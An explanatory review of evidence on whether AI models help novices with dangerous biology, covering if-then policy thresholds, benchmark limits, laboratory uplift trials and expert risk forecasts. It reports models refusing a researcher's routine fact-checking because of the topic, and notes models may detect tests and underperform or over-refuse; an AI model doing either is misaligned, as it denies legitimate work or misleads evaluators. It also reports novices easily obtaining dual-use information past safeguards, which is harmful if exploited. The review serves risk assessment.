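A rating or test score has no practical effect unless someone has decided what to do about it. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), Lee and five co-authors at RAND propose an "if-then" framework that names hazardous capabilities, sets thresholds for them, and links each to a policy response. It also includes steps for governments to take beforehand. They argue that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and that present arrangements cannot respond to a new capability in near real time.

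Specialists at a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly favoured linking concrete triggers to responses agreed in advance. They also wanted to move from broad hypothetical scenarios to things that people can measure. The approach is appealing partly because people who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still agree on a plan. A sceptic who thinks AI won't cross a threshold for decades gives up little by accepting that threshold.

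As a hypothetical example of the framework, suppose a government is concerned about models that can design whole viruses, and decides to test this ability only with phages that infect a harmless laboratory bacterium. About one design in 20 worked in 2025, so officials set the threshold at one in five and have an independent laboratory do the tests. If a new model stays below the threshold, its developer can release it as usual. If it reaches the threshold, the developer must limit access to registered accounts while the laboratory examines how far the ability extends. The government prepares by funding the laboratory and passing any law needed to enforce the restriction before such a model exists.

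A model can land on the wrong side of this one-in-five threshold by chance, especially when few designs are tested. If the laboratory tested 50 designs from a model whose true success rate was 15%, at least one in five would succeed by luck about 21% of the time. With 200 designs, the chance of such a false alarm would fall to about 3%, but the test would cost more and take longer. A small test could also miss a model whose true rate was above the threshold, so officials would have to decide which mistake worried them more.

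An open-weight model has to be tested before its release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The phage test is also an imperfect proxy, since a model could do very well on phages and be useless for viruses that infect animals, or the reverse. A government relying on this one threshold could therefore restrict harmless work and still miss a dangerous capability.

None of these problems justifies waiting. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues that policymakers must be able to distinguish marginal help from dangerous uplift before a powerful new model forces them to decide under pressure. For now, there may be some time to prepare. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes the lead author of another RAND report, in August, as saying that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". This opinion is informed but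 hard to check while many of the thresholds remain undefined.

### The distance between a score and a risk

Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, reviewed hundreds of papers on this subject in 2026. Turner (2026) explains in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* that the review is mostly about what such tests measure and how far the results are from an estimate of real-world risk.

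A test score is a loose guide to risk because it relates to only a few of the steps between intending to cause an outbreak and causing one. If a model's VCT score doubles, the risk could much less than double, or it could more than double if poor troubleshooting advice was the main obstacle.

Laboratory work is the largest gap in these tests. Benchmarks usually present a tidy problem with a known answer, whereas real experiments fail for several reasons at once. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, makes a similar criticism of tests built on charts and images selected for scientific papers. OpenAI's benchmark improves on those tests by using raw experimental data in 100 routine tasks, but the agent still only interprets experiments that somebody else has done. Robots are beginning to do some of the physical work. Chan and colleagues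 describe a system called BioMARS that grew cells about as well as people do by hand. It needed a purpose-built robotic platform, though, so for now it is more relevant to well-equipped institutions than to someone working alone.

Models with high scores still have some surprising weaknesses. OpenAI invited two experts in pandemic science to test whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would produce new ideas for biological threats in response to short, open-ended prompts. They concluded that it struggled to combine known concepts creatively. SecureBio's scientists found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks but still needed human input because its judgement was limited. Both findings rest on the judgement of small groups, and a more persistent user might get further.

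Secrecy makes this evidence harder to evaluate. SecureBio keeps the VCT questions private to keep them out of training data, and OpenAI has not published its two experts' detailed findings because they could draw attention to harmful ideas. These are good reasons, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the answers. This matters for the VCT because specialists get more than three-quarters of the questions in their own fields wrong, and some of those "errors" could be reasonable disagreements with the answer key. Restrictions on AI models can also hinder people who study the risk. When Turner tried to use AI agents to check the facts in his review, nearly every model refused because of the subject, so he checked them himself.

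A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its tests of how well GPT-6 Astra respects boundaries, though those tests were not specific to biology. Awareness of a biology test is unlikely to explain a high VCT score, because a model cannot show knowledge it does not have. But it could make a model hold back and score too low, or refuse more requests than it would in ordinary use, so reassuring results such as low scores and frequent refusals need the most checking.

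Chan and colleagues recommend that future evaluations measure several abilities separately, including planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. Models can already do much of the planning and troubleshooting on a computer. To test whether their help improves physical execution, researchers have to put people in a laboratory, give some of them access to AI, and see who gets the experiment to work.

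## Trials of whether AI helps novices

An uplift trial compares people who have access to an AI model with similar people who do not. Researchers have published few such trials in biology, and only one large trial took place in a laboratory. These trials are also scarce in other areas of AI policy. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports interviews with experts in AI safety and ethics, one of whom said that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet".

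### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, one with AI and one without. Random assignment tends to spread talent, patience and earlier training evenly between the groups, so AI is the most likely cause of any large difference in results. If volunteers chose their own group, the most confident computer users might all choose the same one.

The control group can use the internet but not AI, because uplift is the improvement over what people could do anyway. The people who score the results should not know which group each sample came from, because a scorer who expects AI to help may be generous to the AI group in borderline cases. This is called blinding, and it isn't possible for the volunteers, who know whether they are using a chatbot.

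Researchers also choose one primary outcome and register it before the trial begins. If AI made no difference and a trial had 20 separate measures, about one would still look significant at the usual 5% level, and researchers might be tempted to report that one. Choosing in advance removes the temptation, but it can commit them to a measure that turns out to be too hard for almost all participants.

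The early studies tested planning and involved no laboratory work. In RAND's 2024 red-team study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams role-play attackers planning a biological attack. Expert judges found no significant difference between the plans of teams with an AI model and teams with only the internet. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models are several generations old. The models also refused some requests, so the study partly measured how well the refusals worked. Chan and colleagues note that controlled studies found limited evidence that AI helped substantially more than internet access alone.

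### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the large laboratory trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks trying to complete five tasks. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they probably knew more biology than the general public.

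The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The primary outcome was completing the cell growth, DNA assembly and virus production tasks, which together are a proxy for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff told participants what to achieve, but participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked.

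The 76 people in the control group could search the web and read discussion forums but not post questions. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. Two couriers who had no other role in the research collected the samples, and staff shuffled the two groups' samples together before scoring them.

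Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur by chance about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). The primary outcome therefore gives no sign that AI helped. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked people to predict the result. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed.

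Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% of the control group (P = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found the AI group ahead on 21 of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a short summary of the trial, counts the steps differently and reports that the AI group was ahead on 16 of 17.

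Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI users would succeed on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as often as people without AI. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which means that AI could plausibly reduce success by about a quarter or more than double it. They estimated the probability that AI helped at about 86%. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the results, it is better treated as a reason to run another trial than as a finding.

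### Why nine completions settle so little

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, five in the control group and four in the AI group, so the comparison depends on very few people. Two more completions would have put the AI group ahead. But a statistically significant lead would have required 13 AI users to finish, or 17% of the group, which is more than two and a half times the control group's rate.

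The trial could easily have missed a real doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, far more than did. Most of the tasks were harder than the pilot work had suggested. The exception was growing cells, which more people managed than the researchers had expected.

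The trial is more informative about very large effects. Its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that mid-2025 models made novices ten times as likely to succeed. Even that conclusion applies only to people who had eight weeks, a short course in using AI, and a laboratory that someone else had equipped and stocked. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

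The trial's data are compatible with AI giving novices no help in the laboratory, helping them modestly or doubling their performance. The data therefore do not support the conclusion some people have drawn, that AI does not help novices.

### Why AI helped more on a computer

At about the same time, Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, worked with SecureBio on a study of biology tasks that people do on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions and problems from eight test sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Some tasks took up to 13 hours. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

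Experts had completed four of the test sets without AI, and the novices with AI outscored them on three. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so some participants must have failed to ask for the models' best answers or rejected them. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models despite their safeguards.

The ratio of 4.16 makes the improvement sound larger than the underlying scores do. The critical newsletter commentary *Novice Uplift?* reports that people averaged about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so most answers were wrong in both groups. Those rounded averages give a ratio of about 3.4. Several of the tests also used all-or-nothing scoring, which increases such ratios.

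The design also has weaknesses. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice tests, switching between AI and no AI in a fixed pattern. The other 47 did the long coding tasks, typically one each. Much of the result therefore comes from ten people answering many questions. The comparison with experts may also make the novices look better than they were, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Still, the lower end of the interval is well above 1, and none of these weaknesses seems large enough to explain the whole effect.

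The two studies tested models of the same generation, so newer technology does not explain why their results differ. A better explanation is that a computer task ends with the right answer, while someone in a laboratory still has to carry out the procedure over several days without contaminating anything.

Suppose that 60% of people with only the internet can work out a sound plan for an experiment, that AI raises this to 90%, and that one person in ten with a sound plan can carry it out. The overall success rate would rise from 6% to 9%. In a trial the size of Active Site's, that would be about five completions against seven, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, even though AI had greatly improved the planning.

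The control group in Active Site's laboratory trial also had good help without AI. Participants had eight weeks to search the internet, watch demonstrations and learn from their own failures, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Zhang and colleagues' study used hard written questions, which participants could not work out by trial and error and whose answers may be difficult to find by searching. Access to AI was therefore a bigger advantage over the internet in that study than in Active Site's.

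### What the transcripts revealed

The models often did not give good advice in the laboratory trial, although all this assumes that they did. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), published in November 2026 by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, reanalyses the trial using the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. It concentrates on the DNA assembly task because that task begins with a problem that a person can solve entirely on a computer. Participants had to work out which pieces of DNA to join, and how, before starting work at the bench.

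According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials used a wrong combination of DNA pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. Because only 12 people completed the task, that count made it look as though the other 44 had known what to do but lacked the practical skill to do it.

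That left 29 people with a workable plan, of whom 12 (about 41%) succeeded at the bench. The original coding implied a success rate of 21%. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who got the plan right may also have been the more careful workers.

Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for DNA assembly, and that the AI group requested materials sooner than the control group but no more accurately. It was also the only task on which the AI group's final success rate was lower than the control group's. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is what one would expect if confident bad advice had misled some participants.

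Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better. They conclude that a new trial could find greater uplift, which is reasonable because better models should be able to avoid mistakes of this kind. But they compared the quality of advice, and no one has yet published a repeat of the trial that tests what novices do with the better advice.

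### How strong a barrier tacit knowledge is

The first results from Active Site seemed to support the view that the main barrier is tacit knowledge, a lack of which may also explain Aum Shinrikyo's failure. The models scored better than experts on written tests, but novices with access to the models still failed.

The reanalysis weakens that argument considerably. Of the 60 people who requested materials for DNA assembly, 31 finished with a plan that could not have worked at any skill level. Their immediate obstacle was the flawed plan, which a better model might correct. Practical skill still mattered, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan also failed.

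The two explanations also overlap. An experienced biologist would have noticed and ignored much of the bad advice, but the novices lacked the judgement that comes from practice. Bad advice and missing tacit knowledge together held them back, and removing either problem would have helped. If models become reliable enough, users will need less of this judgement to check the advice they get.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, that learning to follow a whole procedure and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and that learning to work out why an experiment has failed in an unfamiliar way takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but argue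 that the simplest forms of misuse do not require it.

They argue that basic skills are within reach, citing the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students a year who enter iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems. These figures are less persuasive than they sound, because most of those students had teachers, working equipment and colleagues to ask, none of which a person working secretly would have.

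Active Site's control group is better evidence for Jia and colleagues' view. More than half of the group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher, although researchers had expected this to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Yet fewer than 10% completed all three core tasks. Basic techniques seem easier to learn than many people assumed, but getting a series of different techniques to work is still hard.

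Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of an unhealthy cell culture is one of the more useful things a beginner could show a model. But the people who used AI most, or uploaded the most pictures, did no better at growing cells. During the trial, AI users came to think the models were less helpful, while people in the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

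### Two smaller trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five were given OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five only the internet. All ten attempted a routine three-day procedure with bacteria that ended in making a protein.

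On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it finished. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, and laboratory tests confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without. Groups of five are too small to show much. If AI made no difference, random assignment would still give the AI group a lead of four to three, or a larger one, half the time. Experts also helped volunteers who got stuck, which probably made the two groups' results more alike.

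In preparatory work, Romero-Severson and colleagues had volunteers use a version of ChatGPT with voice and video. It repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had none, so a model with extensive knowledge of biology can still give wrong instructions for the equipment in use. The volunteers also found the voice and video distracting and generally went back to reading text. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the red-button problem, but its answers were often so long that they slowed people down.

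Before releasing Beam, its first open-weight model, the American company Reflection AI compared an early version with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. In the trial, described in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 20 people without a science education had five hours to write a plan for laboratory work on a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Nobody did any laboratory work. An expert marked the plans against a list of 14 indicators.

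Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 group would have averaged about 1.1. These results don't establish whether Kimi K3 is more helpful than Beam or whether its group happened to include one unusually capable person.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial could not show this because it had no comparison group using only the internet. It could at most compare the two models with each other, which helps answer the narrower question of whether releasing Beam adds to a risk that Kimi K3 already poses. The many zeros suggest that most beginners cannot get a workable plan from either model in an afternoon. The one high score is a reason for caution, since a developer worried about misuse should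 consider the most successful users as well as the typical one.

### What a trial of current models would need

The obvious next step is to repeat the Active Site trial with the models of late 2026. A trial of the same size would be enough if the effect is now very large. Researchers would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 25%, but about 250 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a doubling of the control group's 6.6% rate.

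Recruiting 500 people for eight weeks would be difficult, but researchers could also learn more from each person. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments and letting everyone attempt every segment, including people who failed the previous one. In Active Site's trial, someone who could not grow cells never got to try producing the virus. With separate segments, researchers could see where AI helps even if hardly anyone completes the whole procedure.

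A third group, given the internet and a correct written plan from an expert but no AI, would help to settle the argument about tacit knowledge. If this group did no better than the control group, practical skill would be the main obstacle, and more accurate models would not help much. If it did far better, the obstacle would be not knowing what to do, and a reliable model could supply that knowledge. The AI group's result would then show how much of that benefit current models provide.

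Participants would also need more than four hours of training with AI, since people who intended harm could practise for months. The trial should include a separate group with some university biology and laboratory experience, because the published laboratory trials have focused on novices.

Finding people who could run the Active Site study was harder than funding it, because the trial took a team of four more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, less than one well-known set of biology questions cost to make, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four new leading models came out during the trial. The co-author therefore proposes running such trials about every six months and using the results to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on each new model measure the right things.

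Romero-Severson and colleagues also want large trials to inform quicker tests, but they doubt that statistical significance is the right goal because they think people and circumstances vary too much. They think researchers would learn more by recording in detail how volunteers use AI and where they go wrong. The reanalysis of Active Site's data partly supports them, since the notebooks explained something that was not visible in the success rates. But a government deciding whether to restrict a model will also want to know how large the effect is, and only a trial with enough people can estimate that.

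If a repeat trial found a large effect, the result would probably remain relevant, because later models are unlikely to be less capable. A finding of no effect would apply only to the models tested and could be out of date within months. Waiting for the result is safer with hosted models than with open-weight ones, which developers cannot withdraw after release.

### The ethical limits

To keep its trial safe, Active Site used harmless materials and chose biologically unrelated tasks, so that participants could not use the results of one in the next. An ethics board approved the trial, and outside advisers considered whether publishing the results would create a risk. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that a procedure has to be safe even when it goes wrong, since beginners make unexpected mistakes. They also think observers should watch the participants at all times.

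These precautions make a trial less realistic. Active Site's participants did not have to buy anything, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, and any of these steps might stop a real novice. A trial that included them would be more informative, but it would also teach hundreds of strangers the whole process. Participants would keep those skills afterwards, even if researchers had screened them and used only harmless materials.

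The METR article says that testing whether AI helps expert teams with new designs would be much harder than testing whether it helps novices, partly because research with dual-use potential needs closer oversight. Success might itself be dangerous, since the team would have produced the knowledge that people are worried about. Researchers could instead give experts a harmless problem of similar difficulty, but someone would have to judge how similar it was.

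## Expert judgements and forecasts of biological risk

A trial can measure how much AI helps people with harmless laboratory work. To estimate the chance of an epidemic, a government would also need to know how many people want to start one, how many of them the police would catch, and how often a release would spread. No experiment can measure these, so researchers ask specialists to estimate them.

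Policymakers rely on such estimates anyway, usually without writing them down. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs many of the surveys in this field, makes this point in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, though he does not want forecasts to be the only tool for hard problems. An official who decides that AI and biology need no new law has in effect judged the risk to be small. Writing down a probability lets other people see and dispute that judgement.

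### How forecasting surveys work

Researchers first define an event precisely enough for people to agree later on whether it happened. "A human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028" is much better than "a serious biological attack", which is too vague, although the origin of an outbreak can stay in dispute for years, as it did in the Sverdlovsk case. Participants then give a probability, often with written reasons. In a Delphi survey, they also see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. Researchers usually report the median, which is the middle answer when the answers are ranked.

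Many surveys include superforecasters, people who did very well in earlier forecasting tournaments. They generally know less biology than the specialists but have more practice at estimating probabilities.

Some questions are conditional. Participants estimate the risk as things stand, then again assuming that AI has reached a particular capability. The difference is only a rough guide to how much they think that capability matters, because someone who imagines an AI model that outperforms the best virologists may also imagine that it can do many other things, and raise their estimate because of those too.

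### The 2025 study

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Several of the other 12 capabilities in the survey led to similar increases, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. The chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade is about 3% at an annual risk of 0.3%, and about 14% at 1.5%.

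The median participant did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The researchers tested this with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025.

The experts' current estimate of the risk is not necessarily 1.5%, because they gave that figure for an event they thought was years away. An event that happens much sooner than expected may turn out to mean less than people had assumed. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 could only play chess, though someone in the 1970s might have expected such a computer to be good at most other intellectual work.

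The experts also estimated how much safeguards would help. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of the study, describes a scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk in that scenario at 1.25%, or 0.4% with two kinds of safeguard in place. These were mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers in major economies, and a requirement to keep the most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions).

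The experts therefore expected the safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. Their forecast assumes that the safeguards work and that governments enforce them widely. It does not apply if anyone can download a highly capable model.

### The 2026 update

Parry and colleagues later surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before and after they learned the results of the Active Site trial. Before they learned the results, the median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the baseline in the earlier study. By then o3 had matched the virologists, so one might have expected an estimate closer to 1.5%.

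The wording does not explain this, because the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have raised the estimate if it had any effect. The panels had different members, some of whom may not have known about o3's result. But a high VCT score probably also seemed less alarming once a model had achieved it and no disaster had followed.

After learning that AI had not measurably helped, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. The virologists overestimated the novices' success the most, with a median forecast that 40% of the AI group would succeed, compared with 16% for the superforecasters. Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between these small groups are noisy. Still, people who have done laboratory work for decades may have forgotten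 how hard it was at first.

The participants also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group succeeded, against 5% of the control group. This fivefold difference would only about double their estimate of the outbreak risk, to 0.7%. That is reasonable, because an attacker would still need a motive and would have to avoid being caught. The participants did not expect such a result soon, and their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, since the participants made them before the reanalysis of the trial showed how often the models' bad advice had held people back.

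The two surveys suggest that forecasters expected AI to pass hard tests later than it did and to help novices more than it did. The faster progress on tests is a reason to worry sooner, but the smaller benefit to novices is a reason to worry less, so it is unclear whether their estimates of the overall risk are too high or too low.

### Building an estimate from steps

Another method is to estimate each step towards an epidemic and multiply the results. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for attacks by one to five people that cause an epidemic killing more than 10,000 people. The model includes how many people have the necessary skill, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, and how often a release would spread widely.

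Righetti estimates the annual risk at 0.15%. He estimates that it would rise to 1.0% if AI helped people plan attacks and also enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower median estimates, 0.1% and 0.6%. The advantage of this method is that critics who think the estimate is too high can identify the step they dispute.

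Righetti's estimates are very uncertain, however. His 90% range is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI capabilities and 0.15% to 13% with them. The ranges overlap, and the risk without AI help could plausibly be higher than his central estimate of the risk with it.

### Two expert meetings

Meetings bring out the reasons for a disagreement better than surveys do. At the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable in June 2025, participants broadly agreed that tests of AI were not keeping up with the models. One pointed out that research influencing policy that year had been published in 2024 and used models created in 2022. Many participants thought that governments could reduce the risk without first agreeing on its size, as long as they combined several safeguards.

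They disagreed about how much AI would speed up dangerous work. Some thought AI could shorten the cycle of designing an experiment, running it and fixing what went wrong. Others thought that tacit knowledge, unpredictable experiments and poor data would still slow people down. The Federation concluded that many of the most serious possibilities "remain speculative".

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on advanced AI, funded and helped organise the event. One of its staff wrote a background paper for participants on how to think about the risks. The paper was fairly balanced and included the reassuring result of RAND's red-team study, but people who have read the same briefing may agree more than they otherwise would. The published account describes support for each view with words such as "several" and "many", so readers cannot tell how evenly participants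 were divided.

Buchanan, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Biosecurity 2026*, summarise a workshop held that March at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Its participants came from the armed forces, government, universities and industry. They agreed that the threat of bioterrorism had generally been low for 30 years. They were cautiously optimistic that it would stay low, mainly because they thought most terrorists want a dramatic attack that people will immediately connect with their cause, and a disease outbreak is a poor way to get one. Like Cross and Carus, the participants saw apocalyptic groups as the exception, but considered them too few and too small to succeed.

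The workshop's views on AI were less consistent. In the session on terrorism, participants thought that making a usable weapon would probably remain too hard for individuals and small groups, because AI cannot replace the many skills involved. In a later session, they thought AI might lower the barriers and help people find or improve harmful agents. The summary's key takeaways go further, stating that "technical barriers seem low" and that the near absence of biological attacks "has no good explanation". These views might be compatible if the low barriers apply only to states and large organisations, but Buchanan and colleagues do not say whether they do.

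Participants also disagreed about the risk from states. Some were sceptical of American government assessments of foreign weapons programmes because so little public information supports them. Others thought Russian and Chinese disinformation about American biological weapons showed that both countries were weakening the taboo against using such weapons.

The workshop's conclusions and the surveys may be closer than they seem. Annual risks of 0.3% and 1.5% are both low by most standards, so the workshop's phrase "relatively low" could describe either. The higher figure, however, would justify far more spending on prevention.

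In August 2026, Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* reported that experts were still divided. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the US response to COVID-19 under President Biden and now runs a company that aims to detect biological threats, worried most about an accidental release from a biological weapons programme. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, stressed that AI cannot remove the need for physical laboratory work. The accident Jha fears would count in Parry and colleagues' survey, which covered accidents as well as attacks, but not in Righetti's model.

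### The sceptics' case

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue that claims that AI increases biological risk need a sound account of how the harm would happen and a robust way to test it. They reviewed the evidence for two accounts of harm, one involving chatbots that help people find information and make plans, and the other involving biological AI models. They found the research immature and often speculative, and saw no immediate risk from the models of the time.

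Filippa Lentzos and three co-authors published *Apathy and Hyperbole Cloud the Real Risks of AI Bioweapons* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists the same year. As the title suggests, they objected to exaggeration without dismissing the danger. The Federation cites their article when explaining that practical knowledge and local conditions affect whether a model's plausible answer leads to a real biological result. Righetti cites it when accepting that state programmes and well-resourced groups need study as well as lone attackers.

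Later trials partly support the sceptics. Active Site's main result fits the view that practical skill is the chief obstacle, but the reanalysis found flawed plans, which weakens the premise that information is no longer a serious barrier. For work on a computer, Zhang and colleagues' study also makes it hard to defend the premise that chatbots add little to an internet search.

No trial has tested motive, so the argument that very few people want to cause an epidemic still depends on the historical record. Peppin and colleagues found no immediate risk from the models of 2024, but this finding cannot be assumed to hold for those of late 2026. Their standard of proof is less dated, and it should apply equally to a company's claim that its latest model is safe.

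### How far to trust the numbers

People who forecast large human-caused epidemics get almost no feedback on their accuracy, unlike weather forecasters, who can check their forecasts every day and adjust. If the true risk of such an epidemic is 0.3% a year, the chance of a decade without one is 97%. If the risk is 1.5% a year, the chance is still 86%. Ten years without one would therefore be very weak evidence of which estimate was better.

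Researchers can check the same forecasters on questions that resolve sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* did this for a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, and found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This result gives no reason to prefer either group's forecast of the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2030, for which *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives medians of 1.22% for experts and 0.25% for superforecasters.

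Righetti mentions a 2005 survey for Senator Richard Lugar in which experts estimated a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. A single 50% forecast cannot be proved wrong, because an event with a 50% chance is as likely to happen as not.

The experts who take part in these surveys may not be typical of their field. Williams and colleagues invited about 1,500 experts to a survey expected to take 5 to 15 hours, and about 3% completed it. Those willing to give that much time may be more worried than their colleagues. The Delphi survey in *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology* (Sabra, Friess and colleagues, 2026) had a much higher response rate, but only 13 experts took part.

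The studies also share people and data, so similar estimates from different studies are not independent confirmation. Righetti co-wrote the 2025 study, drew on a forecasting survey for his own model, and ran the review of that model with help from the Forecasting Research Institute. SecureBio co-created the VCT and helped show that o3 had reached the survey's threshold on that test. Such overlap is normal in a small field, and Righetti also consulted sceptics such as Ouagrham-Gormley.

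Shared assumptions can greatly reduce the value of a large panel. Suppose the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.3, because they read the same papers and attend the same meetings. The average of 46 such experts would be about as reliable as the average of three independent ones (46 ÷ (1 + 45 × 0.3) ≈ 3.2).

Few people have a practical sense of the difference between probabilities as small as 0.1% and 0.3%, so a fall in the median from 0.3% to 0.2% may not mean much. In Parry and colleagues' first survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The choice of average matters when answers are so spread out. If five people answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%, the median is 0.3% but the mean is about 2.3%, almost entirely because of the 10% answer.

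The wording of a question can change the answer even more. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi survey in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A "catastrophic" outcome could be $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms, with no deaths, so this estimate is not necessarily more pessimistic than an annual risk of 0.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, used a much lower threshold for one question and got a much higher probability.

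| Source | Event | Median estimate, unless stated |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Epidemic with over 10,000 deaths, caused by one to five attackers | 0.15% a year (author's estimate) |
| Williams and colleagues | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% in 2028 |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% in 2028, then 0.2% |
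| MIT | Catastrophic outcome from AI-enabled cyberattacks or weapons of any kind | Over 10% by 2030 (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 62% by 2050 |

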